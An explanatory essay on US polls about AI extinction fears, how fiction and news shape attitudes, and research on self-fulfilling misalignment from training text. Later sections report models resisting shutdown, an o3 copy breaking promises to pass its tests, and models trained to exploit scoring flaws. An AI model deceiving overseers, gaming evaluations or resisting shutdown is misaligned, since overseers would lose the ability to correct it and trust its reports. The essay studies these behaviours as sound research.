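Many Americans fear that AI could wipe people out, but how many depends heavily on how pollsters ask.

- YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had 1,128 people choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list that also included nuclear war, pandemics and zombies.
- Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measured how concerned people were that future AI systems could threaten human survival.
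- Politico asked over 2,000 adults about the chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, as Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports.
- *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* gives earlier figures from the Sentience Institute, a research group that has surveyed Americans about AI for several years.

| Poll | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sentience Institute | 2023 | 48% were concerned that AI is likely to cause human extinction |
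| YouGov | August 2025 | 16% put robots or AI among the likeliest causes of extinction |
| Politico, from Landymore | September 2026 | About two thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance, and 17% were "almost certain" |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | 73% were very or somewhat concerned |

These results can all be right. A woman who thinks there is a 2% chance that AI will kill everyone might be very concerned about it, just as she insures her house against fire without expecting one. She might still rank nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic, the three most popular choices on YouGov's list, above AI. The 2026 polls also came as the heads of several AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Fear may well have grown, but we can't tell by how much from polls that asked such different questions.

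The wording of a survey question can also lead people towards an answer. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that half of Americans think such AI is very likely to cause significant harm to humanity if people develop it "without proper safeguards". That phrase implies that the AI lacks protections it needs, which makes harm seem likely. In the institute's test of public knowledge, just under half of people correctly judged AI's ability to deceive humans, and even fewer correctly judged its ability to act to prevent a shutdown. So much of the public's fear probably doesn't come from knowing about experiments in which models did these things.

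### Fear of the machine and fear of its users

People who tell a pollster that they fear AI threatens human survival might expect terrorists to design a virus with it, or an AI to turn against humanity by itself. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose between the two kinds of threat, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so.

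CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. This is compatible with Quinnipiac's 33% if many people fear both AI and other people, but fear other people more. Some of that 33% may not expect machines to have their own values. An agent told to raise a company's share price might do great damage on its own initiative while pursuing the goal its owner gave it.

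At least as many people worry about ordinary harms. Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in the summer of 2026, 69% expected AI to be bad for personal privacy and data security over the same period, and 58% expected it to be bad for employment. When Civiqs (2025) let people explain in their own words why they thought AI unsafe, inaccurate output was among the main reasons.

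Some polls don't separate these fears. Futurism reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of over 4,400 adults in which 67% believed that AI would have consequences beyond our control. Those respondents could have been thinking of a machine that nobody can switch off or of permanent unemployment, which 71% of the same sample worried about.

Few people seem to expect AI to be a wise guardian. In a July 2026 poll of 1,559 American citizens, YouGov (2026) found that 73% did not trust AI to make ethical decisions and 11% did. Among adults under 30, 22% trusted it. The question was about AI in general, and most people were presumably thinking of the systems they know, so someone who distrusts a chatbot's ethics could still believe that a superintelligence would work out right and wrong.

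### Whether films and articles change what people believe

In a 2018 report on how people portray AI, the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, warned that popular stories exaggerate what AI can do, concentrate on humanlike robots, and could misdirect public debate. Two of the researchers involved, Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, sorted the stories into four hopes and four matching fears. For instance, they paired the hope of using AI to defeat one's enemies with the fear that it will rise up against its owners.

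Cave and Dihal then surveyed the British public with Kate Coughlan. According to the summary in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), people felt that the benefits outweighed the concerns in only two of the eight stories, one of which was that AI could make life easier. About half of the respondents could give a plausible definition of AI, and a quarter associated it mainly with robots. The survey measured how people felt about these stories when someone described them, but it doesn't show that the stories caused those feelings, because a person who had never seen a robot film might also dislike the idea of a robot uprising.

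Studies have found that people who watch more science fiction tend to have more favourable views of AI and robots. We might expect the reverse if films about murderous robots made people afraid of AI. The University of Delaware reports a national survey of 1,900 American adults in March 2020, in which 67% of frequent viewers of science fiction thought we should do more to develop AI, compared with 55% of people who didn't watch it. In *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes*, a study of 287 people, those who had seen more robot films had more positive attitudes towards robots, whether the films portrayed robots positively or negatively.

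Both results are only correlations. People who already like technology probably watch more films about it, so even if a frightening film made each viewer slightly more worried, its audience could still be more enthusiastic than everyone else. Research on news coverage has the same problem. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, found that people who followed technology news were more likely to describe AI as social progress and also more likely to describe it as a Pandora's box. They may have just had more to say about AI. A recent review, *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, concludes that science fiction gives people a shared frame of reference for thinking about AI, but that its effect on them depends heavily on context.

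In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) assigned articles to 815 people in the United States to test whether humanlike wording changes views of AI. Each person answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. Some read that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do". Others read the same article without the humanlike wording, where the phrase became "the mechanisms behind them". Two other groups read about systems that recommend films and products, one with humanlike wording and the other with neutral wording.

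The humanlike wording made little or no difference to people's views on who is responsible for harm, whether humans could lose control of AI, or whether it is good for society. Many critics assume that words like "think" lead the public to imagine a mind with its own purposes. That doesn't seem to happen within half an hour, but people see such wording every day for years, and the experiment couldn't measure the effect of such long exposure.

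A fifth group of 97 people had a much lower opinion of AI's effect on society after reading published articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Hou and colleagues found that the data were about 147,000 times more probable if opinions had changed than if they hadn't, a ratio called a Bayes factor. People also became less confident that testing could make AI safe, with a Bayes factor of about 37. The result was inconclusive on whether their opinions had changed about humans losing control of AI.

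The finding about safety testing is weaker than it looks from the number alone. Hou and colleagues asked different questions on that topic before and after the reading, always in the same order, and tested only whether the answers changed, rather than comparing them with another group's. If the later questions were ones people tend to answer with more doubt, measured confidence would have fallen whatever people had read. This problem also affects the questions about losing control, but not the result about society, which rests on a single question.

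The alarming articles were non-fiction. Their effect on readers shows that a direct warning can change some opinions within an hour, but not that fiction such as *R.U.R.* or *Colossus* would do the same. It also doesn't show how long the change lasts.

### What public figures assume

Well-known researchers disagree about whether the revolt in these stories could happen, and they start from different assumptions about intelligence and values.

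Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that any smart AI agent would quickly develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control. This idea is called instrumental convergence. He proposed that developers give AI something like "maternal instincts". A baby controlling its mother was the only case he could think of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one.

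On Hinton's view, intelligence leads an agent to want power as a means to its goals but doesn't lead it to care about anyone, so somebody has to build that in. This fits the orthogonality thesis. The comparison with mothers is less reassuring than it sounds, because a baby gets its mother's attention but doesn't choose where they live, and a devoted mother may treat other people's children badly. Hinton also admitted that he didn't know how to build a maternal instinct into a machine.

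Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued for years that people wrongly connect intelligence with a wish to dominate. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote in a 2019 essay, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, that humans evolved this drive because they are social animals that compete for rank. They argued that a machine has no such history, so it would not want to dominate unless someone built the wish into it.

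LeCun is probably right that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, but a machine could take control without one, as the paperclip maximiser does. He and Hinton disagree less than it first appears. In his 2025 response to Hinton's proposal, LeCun also wanted engineers to build in guardrails, including submission to humans and empathy. Neither expects intelligence to produce good values by itself. They disagree mainly about whether a capable machine with an ordinary goal would try to gain power, and how hard it would be to prevent this.

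Some people expect intelligence to bring kindness. Mo Gawdat, a former Google executive, has suggested that a superintelligence would govern better than today's leaders because intelligent solutions avoid waste, and war is extremely wasteful. This assumes the machine would count human deaths as waste. If its goal were to make paperclips, it might instead count the electricity people use to heat their homes as waste.

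The psychologist Omeonga wa Kayembe (2025) argues in *Exploring Societal Concerns and Perceptions of AI* that goals come from having a body. On this view, humans find their own problems because they get hungry, tired or lonely, while AI only solves problems that someone sets it. Omeonga wa Kayembe criticises the orthogonality thesis on these grounds, since human intelligence combines choosing goals with pursuing them. But if AI can pursue goals skilfully without the needs that give rise to human goals, then skill and goals are separate in machines, at least, much as Bostrom says.

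### Whether revolt stories distract from ordinary harms

Some critics complain that talk of machine revolts distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as invasions of privacy and faulty loan decisions. Many AI researchers sympathise. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the concern that researchers mentioned most often was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%). One researcher worried about how people use much stupider AI for their own benefit, rather than about a machine like HAL 9000 or Skynet, the murderous computers of *2001: A Space Odyssey* and the *Terminator* films.

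However, the public seems able to worry about both human control of AI and harms such as job losses. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October 2026 poll in which about eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers. In Hou and colleagues' experiment, the alarming articles didn't noticeably change whom people blamed for harm or how far they expected AI to replace workers. Omeonga wa Kayembe examined the titles and descriptions of 157 YouTube videos about AI and found that privacy, job losses and misinformation were among the recurring themes.

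Polls can't settle whether stories about superintelligence distract from other problems, such as automated loan decisions, because a person can worry about both. The stories could still take up time that a parliamentary committee would otherwise spend on loan decisions. Testing this would require comparing how legislators and journalists divide their time before and after a wave of alarming stories. Even if the stories did displace other work, that would be bad only if the danger they describe were less important than the work they displaced.

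### Whether "science fiction" is a reason to dismiss the worry

Some people make the opposite complaint, that others reject good arguments about AI because the conclusion sounds like a film. Ortutay and Sanders describe the risk of AI escaping human control as "once the stuff of science fiction". Science fiction writers imagined spaceflight, which later happened, and time travel, which hasn't, so a prediction's resemblance to a film is not evidence for or against it.

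The comparison can add an assumption that isn't in the argument. Suppose an engineer warns that a system rewarded for finishing tasks may deceive its supervisor. A listener who thinks of Skynet may answer that computers don't hate us, though the engineer said nothing about hatred. Someone who expects a machine to be angry might overlook its dishonesty. The late copy of o3 that broke its promises in the reward-seeking experiments showed no sign of hatred and, as far as anyone could tell, acted only to pass its tests.

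I know of no clear evidence on how often this happens.

Only a minority of Americans currently seem to dismiss warnings about AI outright. In the Politico poll, 26% thought AI leaders were warning of disaster as a marketing stunt, while 48% thought AI was already advanced enough to justify a pause in development. To test the effect of the "science fiction" label, researchers could give two groups the same argument about reward-seeking, tell only one group that critics call it science fiction, and ask both to find the argument's weakest step.

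### How stories about AI could teach a model to misbehave

Stories might affect language models more directly than people. When developers train a model to answer as an AI assistant, the model can draw on what it has already learned about how AIs behave, and in many stories an AI that faces being switched off lies to its crew or locks the doors. If the model treats these stories as a guide to its own role, the fear of hostile AI that people express in them could help make the model hostile. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that goes against what the developers intended.

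Suppose a model's training text contains 1,000 passages in which an AI learns that someone is about to shut it down, and the AI resists in 700 of them. A model that matched these proportions would resist 70% of the time. If developers added 3,000 passages in which the AI accepts the shutdown, the model would resist 17.5% of the time (700 out of 4,000). Real networks don't count passages like this, and their responses also depend on the details of each situation. But the example shows how developers might change a model's behavior without removing any stories.

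In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the idea by training language models from scratch on text with varying amounts of discussion of AI behaviour. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Adding invented documents about misaligned AI notably increased misaligned behaviour, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Training the models further to act as assistants reduced these differences but didn't remove them.

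Because the researchers chose the text, the experiment is evidence of causation, not just correlation. But the added documents were synthetic, so it doesn't measure what Čapek's play or the *Terminator* films contribute. If the documents described situations much like those in the tests, the models may partly have learned the right answers to the tests rather than a general disposition. A far more capable model might also rely less on stories about what AIs do, or better recognise which stories apply to it.

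In January 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that they had further trained versions of an existing model on invented documents about Claude. Some documents described Claude as often exploiting flaws in how people score its work, and others described it as never doing so. The models moved towards the behaviour described in their documents, although the documents contained no instructions or examples of such exploits. Standard training afterwards removed the most serious cases.

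These findings are not a reason to stop writing about dangerous AI. A model trained on text that never mentioned the idea would be less useful to anyone trying to prevent the danger, and the largest change Tice and colleagues report came from adding examples of AI behaving well. They recommend that developers consider a model's behavior, as well as its abilities, when choosing the text for its first stage of training.

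The findings also make some evidence about machine values harder to interpret. When a model resists being switched off, people may conclude that it has become clever enough to want to survive, but it may instead have worked out that it can't finish its task once it is off, or be behaving as AIs do in stories. Researchers could separate the last two explanations by telling a model about its shutdown either halfway through a task or after it has finished. A model that resisted only to complete its work would have no reason to resist afterwards, whereas one that was copying fictional AIs might still do so. Researchers could then repeat the test on a model trained without stories of machines that resist shutdown. If that model also resisted halfway through its task, the stories could not fully explain the resistance.
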